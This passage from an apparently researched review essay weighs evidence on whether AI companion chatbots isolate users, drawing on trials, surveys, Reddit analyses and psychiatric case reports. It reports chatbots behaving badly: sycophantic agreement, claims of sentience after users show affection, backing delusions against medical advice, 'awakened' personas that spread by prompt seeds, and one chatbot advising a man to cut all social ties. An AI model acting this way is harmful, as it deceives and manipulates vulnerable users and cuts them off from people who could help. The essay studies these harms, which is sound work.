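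This fits poorly with the conversion model, in which the bond comes first. It also doesn't quite fit the simplest displacement theory, in which only hours of use matter. People who had used AI for more time each day did not benefit more from giving it up, but those who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did, perhaps because asking the chatbot had become a habit.

Zhao and colleagues could not hide from participants what they were giving up. The two-week group could earn $80 for abstaining and the one-day group less than $6, so the two-week group had more reason to think abstaining was important and to notice its benefits. More people also dropped out of the one-day group (26% versus 14%), although an analysis that corrected for this gave similar results. However, almost a fifth of those who finished the two weeks had used AI during that time, which probably made the measured effect smaller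 than the real one.

### Warmer and more flattering models

Other researchers gave every participant a chatbot and varied how it behaved. In the largest such trial, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers used a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers, to change the model's internal calculations. Adding it made the model seek a relationship with the user, and subtracting it made the model avoid one. They produced five versions by changing the vector's strength. The warmest joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and confided in the user, while the coldest was formal and distant.

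People formed stronger bonds with the warmer versions. On 100-point scales, they felt more understood (by 10 points) and were sadder when conversations ended (by 6). They also had a stronger desire for AI companionship in the future (by 6) and saw the model as more of a friend and less of a tool (by 14). Attachment was strongest with a moderately warm model, and the very warmest put some people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that typical models released in 2025 were fairly close to the level of warmth that produced the most attachment.

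People noticed at once whether the model remembered earlier conversations, but its memory had almost no effect on attachment beyond making it seem slightly more like a friend. Companies may be wrong to think that a companion must remember details like birthdays for users to become attached to it, or a shared history may take longer than a month to affect attachment.

Enjoyment and attachment changed differently over time. At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Meanwhile, sadness at parting grew, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Among all participants, 23% came to want the model more while liking it less. This pattern was more common among people who discussed personal matters with a warm model than among those who discussed politics with a cold one,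 a difference of one person in every 11.

At the end, participants could use their own time to say goodbye to the model, and 44% did. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of a separate group of 1,506 people who had talked to it only once. People were not randomly assigned to the month or the single conversation, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Politeness would also explain some of the goodbyes.

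This attachment did not show up as isolation. Kirk and colleagues combined loneliness and contact with family and friends into a single measure of social health. Users of the warm version scored 0.04 standard deviations higher on it than users of the cold version (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.10). People became attached without much change in their other relationships, which is the pattern Greil and Rudy found in the less demanding religious groups.

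However, this comparison can't show whether chatbot use itself reduces time with other people. Both groups spent the same few minutes a day talking to a chatbot. If any chatbot has this effect, the warm and cold versions would have had it equally, and the difference between them would still be close to zero.

One belief did change. After a month with a warm model, people were about five points more inclined to think that AI is really conscious, while a single conversation had no such effect. Kirk and colleagues asked about consciousness only at the end, so they can't tell whether friendship came before the belief, as it did among Moon's followers. A slightly different opinion about AI is also a much smaller change than adopting a new worldview.

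Flattery had a different effect from warmth. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters over three weeks. The researchers chose topics on which the user might be in the wrong, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that agreement could be harmful.

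People who used the sycophantic chatbot spent as much time with others as people who used the neutral one, but they were slightly less satisfied with their social interactions (5.51 out of 7, against 5.70). They also came to feel almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives. They rated the people only 0.13 points higher, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. The sycophantic group was nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to a close friend or relative.

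In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 592 people discussed a real problem with a chatbot once and then imagined discussing it with someone close to them. After talking to the sycophantic version, they expected to need more effort to make that person understand (0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through (0.26). If they then didn't raise the problem with a friend, the friend would have no chance to object. These results are therefore more relevant to the neutralization of outside ties than any measure of hours.

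The experiment measured expectations, not later conversations, so it is unknown whether they did say nothing. The drop in satisfaction also comes from comparing two chatbots. The group without a chatbot answered questions only at the beginning and end, so the weekly ratings do not show whether sycophancy lowered satisfaction or neutral conversation raised it.

Ibrahim and colleagues found that the strength of people's social networks made no difference to the main results. This contradicts a prediction from research on conversion that people with few outside ties would be the most susceptible, as they were at the Unification Church workshops. However, the study drew on the general population, so it may have included too few truly isolated people to detect a difference.

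### A few hours of conversation and months of conversion

The trials involved far too little contact to count as intensive interaction. Participants in the four-week ChatGPT trial talked to it for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours in total. Ten minutes a day with Replika comes to three and a half hours over 21 days. A guest at a Unification Church training camp spent longer than that with members in one day, and Miss Lee's first American converts professed belief for many months before they fully committed.

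Participants also had not sought out their companion. They signed up for a paid study, talked to the chatbot as instructed and knew the study would end. Probably few were at a turning point such as a divorce or a move to a strange town, although the Canadian students were. Lofland and Stark's model would therefore also predict that very few participants change much in a month.

Averages can also hide a large effect on a few people, much as Langone and other critics argued about Barker's workshop figures. Kirk and colleagues had enough participants to show that an average loss of social health greater than 0.02 standard deviations was unlikely. But an average loss of that size could mean that the warm model lowered social health by a full standard deviation in one person in 50 and did not affect anyone else. Among tens of millions of users, one in 50 would be hundreds of thousands of people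 or more.

The trials do provide evidence against the claim that a companion quickly draws the typical user away from other people. If this happened to most users within weeks, at least one of the larger trials should have shown a clear fall in contact with others, and none did. The 2026 abstinence trial is the partial exception, but the likely cause there was convenience.

No trial seems to have assigned heavy companion use to isolated people, the group there is most reason to worry about. The closest is a Japanese trial, reported in *Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention*, with 73 lonely people aged 65 or over who lived alone. They had a small talking robot at home for four weeks, half of them immediately and half after a wait. Human operators took part in the robot's conversations, so any benefit may have come from contact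 with people.

Pooling the trials with older people does not yet show whether AI programs and robots reduce loneliness. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combines three trials that measured loneliness, in which 95 people were given an AI program or robot and 95 were not. The average effect was a reduction of 0.67 standard deviations, but the confidence interval runs from a reduction of 2.57 to an increase of 1.23, so the results are compatible with both a very large benefit and serious harm.

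An ethics committee would hesitate to approve an experiment that gave lonely people a companion and told them to talk to it for four hours a day. Paying half of a group of existing heavy users to stop, as Zhao and colleagues did with ChatGPT users, would be easier to defend, though some might find the separation painful. That design would probably understate any harm from companion use, because participants would get their evenings back at once, but a friend they stopped calling two years ago might not return within a fortnight.

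No experiment has randomly assigned people to use a companion for a year. The studies that last that long, such as the survey of Character.AI users in *Living with AI Companions* (2026) and the four-country panel described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, follow people who chose how much to use a chatbot.

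## Surveys and studies that follow users over time

Surveys can reach people who chose a companion chatbot themselves and have used it for a year or more. Many surveys question each person only once, but a few studies follow the same people over time.

### Character.AI users at a single point

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three of its characters. The final version appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. About half had used the app for over a year. Participants rated six statements about their well-being on a scale from 1 to 7 and reported how many relatives and friends they could talk to about private matters. Of the participants, 237 also donated chat histories, totaling 464,687 messages.

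The number of companion users in this group depends heavily on how they are counted. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% used words like "friend" or "romantic partner" when describing the relationship in their own words. Among those who donated chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that a language model classified as companionship. This last figure overstates how many users have emotional bonds with chatbots, because people use Character.AI for role-play, and a love scene may be part of a story.

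People who named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots scored 0.48 points lower on well-being than people who used them just as intensively for something else, about the same as the gap between single people and people with a partner (0.47). Companion users identified in the other two ways also scored lower. The gap was 0.22 points when people were matched on their number of close ties but not on intensity of use.

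The gap was wider among heavy users. It was about 0.4 points at an average intensity of use and 0.7 points at one standard deviation above that. It widened similarly among people who were more willing to tell chatbots personal things. Both patterns were statistically significant only when Zhang and colleagues counted as companion users the roughly 133 people who gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, and not when they went by people's own descriptions of the relationship.

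Zhang and colleagues tested whether the gap was wider for people with few close ties, and their data favored a model with no such difference by more than six to one. The conversion model predicts that companions isolate people with weak outside ties the most, so this result does not support it. The result does not refute the model either, because the finding concerns well-being rather than isolation.

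There is some evidence of selection. Character.AI users whose social networks were one standard deviation smaller than average were about three percentage points more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using it. But single people were about five points less likely to name companionship than people with partners, and all the background traits together explained only about 3% of the variation in who named it.

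### The users who did well

Across the whole sample, people who used chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being, by 0.27 points for each standard deviation of intensity. This link was stronger among people with few close ties. The same result can also be read as a sign that heavy chatbot use weakens the benefit people get from their friends, which is how Zhang and colleagues interpret it. Neither reading fits the summary in Stanford University's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users*, which links intense use among people with small networks to poor well-being.

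According to the supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), the questionnaire measured "intensity" by asking how much time people spent with chatbots, whether they would be sorry to lose them, and whether they were proud to tell people about them. People who are proud to tell others about a chatbot have probably told someone, so analyzing the pride question separately would be an easy first test of whether secrecy is part of what makes companions isolating. If it is, open users should do better than secret ones who spend as much time chatting. Nobody seems to have done this analysis.

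Zhang and colleagues also asked everyone how chatbots had helped and harmed them. One person said they had become "better at social interaction in awkward situations", and another wrote, "I do not talk to my husband anymore". These answers show that chatbots can both help and harm users, or at least that users believe they do. They don't establish how often either happens, because the researchers asked everyone for a harm and a benefit, whether or not they had noticed any.

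Diyi Yang, who leads the laboratory behind the study, told Stanford that "in many cases, people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". The survey questioned each person only once, so it can't show what chatbots do to people, a limitation stated in the published study. Three of its six well-being statements also concern loneliness, support from others and belonging. Someone who was already lonely and lacked support and belonging before discovering Character.AI would have a low score and a good reason to look for company there.

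Surveys elsewhere have found no link or the opposite one. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness. Neuroticism, the size of a person's social network and problematic use were better predictors. Chen, Yang and Chang (2026) surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou for *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*. Those who used AI for company were less lonely, especially if they had few human ties, but users who depended on it emotionally were lonelier. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study in which companion use was associated with higher well-being, most strongly among lonely people.

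The studies may disagree partly because they compare different groups. Everyone in the American survey used Character.AI, so it compared one kind of user with another. Comparing users with non-users is different, because an older person who has learned to use a chatbot may be healthier or better supported than one who hasn't. Chen and colleagues adjusted for health, household and digital circumstances, but their participants were volunteers, not a random sample.

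### What a second survey adds

A second survey can help tell displacement from selection. In an invented example, researchers survey two towns in May. In each town, people who use a companion chatbot see friends four times a month on average, and non-users see friends eight times. The two towns' May results are identical.

The researchers had also surveyed both towns in January, before anyone had a companion. The table shows how many times a month people saw friends, on average.

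| Imaginary town | Later users, January | Users, May | Non-users, January | Non-users, May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 8 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Selection | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |

Suppose that in two towns, chatbot users see their friends half as often as their neighbors do. In the first town, they were as sociable as their neighbors until they took up a chatbot, which displaced half of their contact with friends. In the second, they already saw friends this rarely, and the chatbot changed nothing. Displacement and selection can both occur in real populations, so researchers test whether people with less contact in January are more likely to have taken up a chatbot by May, and whether people who use a chatbot more go on to lose contact.

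Two surveys can still be misleading. In a third imaginary town, the later users also saw friends eight times a month in January. In February they went through breakups and lost the friends they had shared with their partners, and in March they downloaded a companion. The surveys would show eight visits in January and four in May, as in the displacement town, even though these users lost their friends before they started using the chatbot. Monthly surveys or a question about breakups would reveal the order.

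Researchers can also make the opposite mistake, taking an effect of companion use for selection, when people already have a companion at the first survey. If using it halved their social life two years ago and nothing has changed since, they might report four meetings in both January and May, which would look like selection. About half of Zhang and colleagues' participants had used Character.AI for over a year, so even a second survey could miss early losses.

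### Twelve months in four countries

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed adults for a year to see whether using AI for companionship affected loneliness and whether loneliness affected that use. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, the 2,149 participants lived in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia, and answered up to four surveys, four months apart. At each survey, between 26% and 30% had used chatbots socially, which included asking for advice about life decisions as well as looking for company.

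People who felt more emotionally isolated at one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, which is selection. People whose social use had increased also tended to feel more isolated four months after that, as they would under displacement. Together, the two effects would make isolation and social chatbot use reinforce each other.

When Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict feeling less connected. The evidence that lonelier people turn to chatbots is therefore stronger, since it held on both measures. The evidence that chatbots make people lonelier rests on one question about emotional isolation.

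Elizabeth Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that feelings of isolation come and go, while a sense of being connected is closer to a stable part of how people see themselves. She would expect any changes to be "relatively subtle". This explanation is plausible, but she offered it after the results were in, and Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory. With a sample this large, a subtle change can also be statistically significant without mattering much to participants.

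Fewer than half of the participants (979) answered all four surveys. The study would understate the harm if people who became very isolated were more likely to stop answering, and overstate it if contented people were more likely to get bored and stop.

The study is also a rare test of Lofland and Stark's turning point. Folk and Dunn asked about events such as moving, breaking up, starting a steady relationship and becoming a parent, and none of these predicted more social chatbot use at the next survey. Breakups were followed by lower social connection, as one would expect. These results count against the idea that people typically turn to a chatbot when their lives are disrupted. However, few people go through a breakup in any four months, and a person who relied on a chatbot for three weeks after one could easily have stopped by the next survey.

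Average social use did not rise significantly during the year. If companions regularly drew people from occasional chats into daily or hourly contact, the average should have risen, unless about as many people were losing interest.

*Living with AI Companions* looks at people who kept using a chatbot between two surveys. How intensively they used it at the first survey did not directly predict their well-being at the second (coefficient −0.02, confidence interval −0.13 to 0.09). There was a small indirect link (−0.06), because heavy users at the first survey tended to be heavy users at the second, when heavy use went with lower well-being. The links for companionship and self-disclosure were equally small or smaller.

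The second step in that chain compares use and well-being at the same moment, so it has the weakness of any single survey. The analysis also leaves out people who had quit, whether because the companion was making them miserable or because they had made new friends and no longer wanted it.

### Replika users' posts before and after

Surveys rely on what people tell researchers about themselves, but Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, used what people had written on Reddit for other reasons. They identified 3,451 active users by searching a large Replika forum for the phrases "my Replika" and "my Rep". They then collected each user's posts and comments from the year before and the year after the user first wrote in a Replika forum.

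Yuan and colleagues compared these users with three groups: people who posted in forums about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who posted about films or cute animals and had not written about AI assistants. People in the last group had no starting date, so the researchers assigned each of them an arbitrary day on which they had posted.

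To match Replika users with non-users, Yuan and colleagues first estimated each person's propensity score, the probability that they would be a Replika user given their earlier behavior. They based the estimate on how often people posted, their 500 most common words, and how much of their writing expressed grief, loneliness, depression, anxiety, stress or suicidal thoughts. They then sorted everyone into 100 bands by score and discarded bands with fewer than five users or fewer than five non-users. In the remaining 70 bands, they compared 1,984 Replika users with non-users who had similar scores. They measured how much each group had changed from one year to the next, so that a constant difference between the groups would cancel out.

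After Replika users started posting about Replika, their lonely language was 63% to 106% higher relative to the three groups, and their language about suicidal thoughts was 28% to 52% higher. These percentages are large partly because such posts are rare. In a separate regression, the extra increase in lonely posts was about half a percentage point, or one more lonely post in every 200. Replika users' posts also focused more on relationships with others, which was a positive change.

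The gap in loneliness arose mainly because lonely language declined in the three comparison groups of similar people. On the study's measure of change, it fell by 0.30 to 0.47 in those groups and barely moved among Replika users (0.03).

A chatbot could have that effect by keeping people lonely who would otherwise have recovered. But the matching might produce the same pattern. To find a film fan who sounded as lonely as a future Replika user, the researchers had to pick one who had just had an unusually lonely year. Many of these film fans would have been lonely only temporarily and would sound less lonely a year later. If the future Replika users were lonely for more lasting reasons, they would not recover, and a gap would appear between the groups even if Replika had no effect. Yuan and colleagues checked that the groups had followed parallel trends beforehand, which makes a hidden difference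 less likely but does not rule this one out.

The starting date is also a problem, because it marks a person's first post in a Replika forum, which may come months after they installed the app. People may be more likely to join a forum when something is troubling them, and joining gives them a new place to write about being lonely. In one post paraphrased in the study, someone who was losing friends asked whether Replika could help. Under the study's rules, a first post like that would count as evidence from after the person started using Replika, even though the loneliness came before.

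### Loneliness is easier to measure than contact

Almost all of these studies measured how people felt, but the claim that companions isolate users is about what happens to their relationships. The table shows how close each study came to measuring that.

| Study | Main outcome | Information about contact with people |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Well-being | Number of close ties, asked once |
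| Folk and Dunn | Emotional isolation and sense of connection | Feelings about other people only |
| Yuan and colleagues | Emotional language on Reddit | Replies to other Reddit users |
| Liu and colleagues | Loneliness | Size of social network, asked once |
| Chen and colleagues | Loneliness | Human ties, asked once |

Measuring the size of someone's network once helps to detect selection, but it doesn't show whether the network is shrinking. The Reddit study came closer to measuring behavior because it compared how often people replied to others with how often they started their own posts. By this measure, Replika users replied less than people who posted about voice assistants but more than people who posted about films and animals. However, replies to strangers on Reddit are a poor proxy for time spent with family.

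*Living with AI Companions* is an exception, at least judging by its subtitle, which links sustained companionship to lower well-being through "lower human interaction."

*Companion-oriented AI chatbot use and loneliness among Chinese emerging adults* asked young people directly whether AI had replaced some of their offline time with others. Loneliness was related to saying that it had, but not to companion use itself. This fits the idea that a chatbot does harm when it replaces time with people and little harm when it adds to it. But the young people had to judge for themselves whether AI was the cause, and a lonely student who spends every evening with a chatbot may blame it for a lack of company that began before they used it.

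None of the studies in the table shows whether the people close to a user know about the chatbot and feel able to object to it.

### How common strong attachment is

Estimates of how many people are attached to a chatbot range from more than a quarter of adults to fewer than one in 500, mainly because they measure different things. At the broad end, 27% of American adults who use the internet have significant emotional or social interactions with AI, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*. The four-country study found a similar 26% to 30%. A third of the Americans who have such interactions consider the AI a friend, or about 9% of adults online.

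That last step relies on *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026), a survey of 1,000 people who already used AI for emotional or social purposes. The survey's margin of error of 3.7 points makes little difference here. A much larger uncertainty is what respondents meant by "friend", since people also use the word for a colleague they like and never see outside work.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives a much narrower estimate. The company looked for signs of an exclusive attachment to ChatGPT "at the expense of real-world relationships", well-being or obligations. In October 2025 it estimated that about 0.15% of users in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed potentially heightened emotional attachment. This is closer to emotional dependence than to an affective bond, and its definition already includes some isolation.

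In September 2026, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users. If the same share showed these signs, that would be 1.8 million people a week.

The true number could be far from that. OpenAI acknowledges that such conversations are hard to detect and that a system that catches a useful share of them will also flag others wrongly. Because these conversations are so rare, wrongly flagging just one ordinary user in 1,000 would mean that about 1.2 million of the 1.8 million were mistakes. The system will also miss people who are deeply attached but don't show it in what they type, and a weekly figure leaves out those who were attached last month or will be next month.

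The percentage is also more than a year old and comes from a time when OpenAI was changing how ChatGPT responds to attached users. Newer models might produce more attachment or less. The calculation supports only a rough range, from a few hundred thousand to several million ChatGPT users a week.

It does not cover Replika, Character.AI and similar apps, where strong attachment is probably more common because people go there for a character rather than for help with a task. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' survey agreed on average (5.0 on a scale of 1 to 7) that they would be sorry if the characters were no longer available, but were roughly neutral (3.6) about feeling out of touch after a while without them. Being sorry to lose the characters is weak evidence of strong attachment, since most people would say the same of a favorite television series.

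If OpenAI's rate is roughly right, ordinary surveys will include very few of the people who cause the most concern. Even if all 2,149 participants in the 12-month study had used ChatGPT every week, only about three would have shown signs of such an attachment at any one time.

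## Identity change in user communities and clinical reports

The people most attached to chatbots are easier to find in online forums, support groups and psychiatric clinics than in ordinary surveys. Their posts, chat logs and medical records give some idea of what a change of identity looks like, but can't show how common it is. A rewritten life story is the most useful sign of conversion to look for, because it is the only one sociologists proposed that turned out to be unique to converts.

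### A forum for people with AI partners

*My Boyfriend is AI*, a study by a team based mainly at the MIT Media Lab, analyzed 1,506 posts from Reddit's main community for people with AI partners, which had more than 27,000 members. Reddit provided only the top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025. A language model classified each post in 19 ways, including by the benefits and harms its writer described. A second model repeated the classification and agreed only moderately with the first (the average correlation was 0.52 for classifications that allowed one answer per post).

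In 10.2% of posts, the writer started using the chatbot for something other than companionship, usually a practical task, and in 6.5% the writer deliberately sought a companion. The rest didn't say. One member and a chatbot named Mac spent months on poetry and problem-solving before any romance. ChatGPT came up in 36.7% of posts, compared with 2.6% for Character.AI and 1.6% for Replika.

The forum may shape these stories. Newcomers usually read it for a long time before posting, and their introductions follow a recognizable script in which they fall in love without planning to. Such a story also counters the suspicion that only desperate people date chatbots. Converts' testimonies have the same weakness as evidence, since converts learn from other members how to tell them.

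The table shows how often posts described particular effects.

| Effect described | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| Clear overall benefit | 25.4% |
| Less loneliness | 12.2% |
| Emotional dependence or addiction | 9.5% |
| Confusion about what is real | 4.6% |
| Avoiding relationships with people | 4.3% |
| Better relationships with people | 3.1% |
| Clear overall harm | 3.0% |
| Damaged relationships with people | 2.0% |
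| AI in place of human relationships | 1.1% |

These figures are shares of popular posts in a supportive forum, so they are weak evidence of how many users benefit or suffer. Someone whose companion made them miserable has little reason to stay in the forum, and other members may not upvote the complaint. Only 9.1% of the posts, or about 137, addressed the effect on human relationships. Among those, neutral or mixed effects were the most common, and improvement was somewhat more common than damage.

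Withdrawal can also be partial. One member had lost interest in dating people because it wasn't "worth the risk of being hurt", but still spent time with friends.

Some members say their companion helps their relationships with people. A member with borderline personality disorder described seeing an insult in every small glance, which made conversation exhausting. Talking to a companion named Solin was restful and left energy to "invest into talking more to my human friends". Another member's husband welcomed the AI relationship because he could see his wife changing for the better. The Solin account is persuasive because it explains how a chatbot could support friendships instead of replacing them, but it would be stronger if the friends had noticed a difference.

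### Rings, weddings and belief

One member wears rings for two companions, Michael and Eric, and carries plush toys of the characters who inspired them. The member knew the wedding ceremony was role-play, calling it "a little ChatGPT roleplay wedding", but counted the relationship among the best of their life and had cried over OpenAI's plans to stop its models from feigning love.

That combination seems common. The language model classified 42.2% of posts as treating the companion as substantially human while suspending disbelief, 7.5% as conscious role-play, and only 1.3% as treating the companion as fully human. Another member regularly asks a companion about the code behind its answers and finds that this strengthens the attachment.

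Some members also retell their life stories. One recalled burying emotions for years until a companion named Caelan drew them out. Alternation describes this change better than conversion, because it involves a new account of the self but doesn't require a new view of the world. Plenty of people credit a therapist or a spouse with the same thing.

However, the forum is a poor place to look for changed beliefs about AI. Its moderators ban discussion of whether AI is conscious because they think it derails the conversation, so members who have come to believe that a companion is a living being can't say so there.

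### Stigma, secrecy and the company of other users

One member who had told nobody at work or at home wrote that the secret "makes me feel distant from my own life at times". Another did tell the people they had been closest to all their life, but those people reacted as if the writer had gone mad and suddenly "felt a million miles away".

Neither member mentions giving up a job or a home, so their accounts suggest that stigma alone can weaken outside ties. Greil and Rudy's comparison could not show this. Two posts are too few to show how often it happens, and the study's figures on secrecy help little because most posts mentioned no human partner. Only 0.7% of posts mentioned hiding a companion from a human partner, while 4.1% mentioned a partner who knew.

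The forum provides fellow believers, which a chatbot alone cannot. Of its posts, 28.5% sought validation, 18.6% offered support, and 1.9% warned of risks. When a stranger asked one member whether they were "mentally insane" for wanting to marry a robot, the member laughed about it with their companion and turned the insult into a celebratory picture for the other members. The soldier in Oklahoma had used his mother's objection in a similar way. Some members even discovered the forum through posts attacking it.

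Members of a user community may be the first people to hear about an AI companion that someone has kept secret for years. Telling them makes the user less isolated, but it does little to restore outside scrutiny of the relationship, because nearly everyone in the community approves.

### Awakened personas and the Spiral

Other forums are full of the talk about AI consciousness that this one forbids. Adele Lopez, who named spiralism, looked through hundreds or perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, she describes how a typical case developed in 2025. In April, a user announced that ChatGPT had "awakened" as a persona with its own name. By May the user was posting joint statements with the persona and calling the pair a "dyad", and the account's earlier interests had faded.

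A project came next, such as writing a manifesto, building a website, campaigning for AI rights, or spreading "seeds", which are prompts meant to awaken more personas. Lopez's *Parasitic AI* (CivAI, March 2026) reports projects in about 30% of cases. The personas' messages often gave the user the title "Flamebearer".

A new title, a mission and a single topic of conversation look like conversion, but the posts are weak evidence of what the users believed because, by the summer, chatbots were writing almost everything on some of these accounts. One user joked that they had become "copy and paste bots". Many also said that they knew little about the subject and that the theory only "might" be right. Balch's UFO recruits misled him by acting more certain than they felt, and chatbot-written posts are even weaker evidence of belief because the recruits had to speak the jargon themselves.

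Lopez thought the people most likely to be affected were heavy users of psychedelics or cannabis, people with a mental illness, neurodivergence or a brain injury, and people already interested in mysticism. The Spiral would usually be an alternation for someone in the last group. She had no comparison group of unaffected ChatGPT users, so these are impressions. Romantic role-play did not seem to matter, which fits poorly with the idea that an affective bond comes first, but many dyads became romantic once the persona had "awakened".

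The change can happen quickly, even to someone in a close relationship with another person. In a Rolling Stone interview quoted by FlowingData (2025), a teacher said her partner of seven years had first used ChatGPT to organize his day. Within four or five weeks, she said, he was crying over messages that called him "spiral starchild" and "river walker" and, in her words, "would listen to the bot over me".

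The believers' shared symbol and doctrine seem to have come partly from the chatbots and partly from other people. Lopez has since drawn similar talk from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model whose training data ended in August 2024, according to TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026). That was months before spiralism became popular, so this model can't have learned it from the believers' forums. Users also copied it from one another, and about half of the few seeds that Lopez tested worked.

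Lopez's rough estimate is 10,000 cases at one point in 2025. The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into* quotes Rolling Stone's description of believers working together on Reddit and Discord to spread their message. Gizmodo relays Rolling Stone's judgment that the groups' terms have no consistent meaning and serve as "atmospheric texture". Cult researcher Matthew Remski called Spiralism "a shared spiritual hobby" with a powerful agitator, in remarks that CultNEWS101 (2025) reposted.

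*Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), written before spiralism appeared, predicts that religious movements centered on AI will grow. It compares them to Spiritualism, the 19th-century movement that sought contact with the dead and arose partly in response to the telegraph.

### Delusions in medical records and chat logs

A delusion is a belief that a person holds firmly despite contrary evidence. In psychosis, delusions often come with hallucinations or disorganized thinking. Lopez considers psychosis the exception among spiralists. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, written by psychiatrists, likewise describes "spiritual awakening" experiences that can destabilize people without being a recognized mental illness. "AI psychosis" refers to psychotic symptoms that appear or get worse while someone is using a chatbot, and *The Parallel Consultation* stresses that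 it is not an established diagnosis.

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28 whose chatbot use appeared to have worsened their psychosis, or about one in 7,700. They also found 17 patients with psychosis who had used chatbots harmlessly, for example to look up recipes.

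Of the 28 patients, 24 had a history of outpatient care and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital, but 17 were having their first psychotic episode. Bergson and colleagues judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 patients and set off new ones in only three, who had previously been healthy. In six others, the AI had become the subject of the delusion. Most patients were therefore already vulnerable, often at an early stage of psychosis.

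A Danish search of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients' records found 38 patients whom chatbot use seemed to have harmed, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. Worsened delusions were the most common problem, but the count also includes suicidal thoughts and eating disorders, so it is not comparable with the American count. Both searches depended on what clinicians happened to write down, so they probably missed many patients whom nobody had asked about chatbots. They also can't show what would have happened to the patients they did find if those patients had not used a chatbot.

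It is hard to isolate the chatbot's role in single cases. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice, but whose mania came from drugs. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. When she asked about past lives, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She arrived at the hospital with a fever after a week without sleep, so her doctors also investigated physical causes.

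All 19 users in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* treated the chatbot as sentient at some point and expressed affection for it. The paper reports romantic interest from 15 users in one place and from all 19 in another. Six logs contained rituals, some meant to carry a persona from one session to the next. One user tried to found a church and wrote at length as a prophet uniting figures from several religions.

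In these conversations, after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 3.9 times as likely as usual to claim or imply sentience in the next three messages. This is a small-scale version of the order Lofland and Stark observed, in which people formed a bond before they accepted the doctrine. But the researchers kept only logs that contained signs of delusion, so they can't say how many affectionate users never develop delusions.

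### Whether contact with others fell before or after

The largest set of personal accounts comes from the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reports that the group had documented almost 300 cases. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 185 reports sent to the group, 95 from the people affected and 90 from relatives, partners and others. Clinicians identified delusions in 102 of the reports. The most common theme, in 47 of those, was that the AI was conscious.

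Isolation appeared in 56.8% of the reports, but the rate was 54 percentage points higher in reports from relatives and others than in reports from the people affected. Calculated from the totals, the rates were about 84% and 31%. Someone who talks to a companion all evening may not feel isolated, even if their partner notices that they have stopped talking to the family. The relatives may also have written about more severe cases.

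They also disagreed about earlier illness. Of the people affected, 55% mentioned a psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 9% of the others. Relatives may not know about a diagnosis or think to mention it, so a family's claim that someone was well before using the chatbot needs checking. News stories often depend on such claims. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* advises similar caution about dependence, because the stories give journalists' and families' interpretations, not validated measurements.

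Morrin and colleagues do not report when the isolation began. Companionship was the most common reason for using the chatbot (20.0%), which suggests that some people already lacked company when they started using it. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) lists a teenage immigrant with schizophrenia who was isolated and bullied by other children before she turned to chatbot characters for company. But it also lists a man with delusions about living in a simulation, whose chatbot advised him to cut all social ties.

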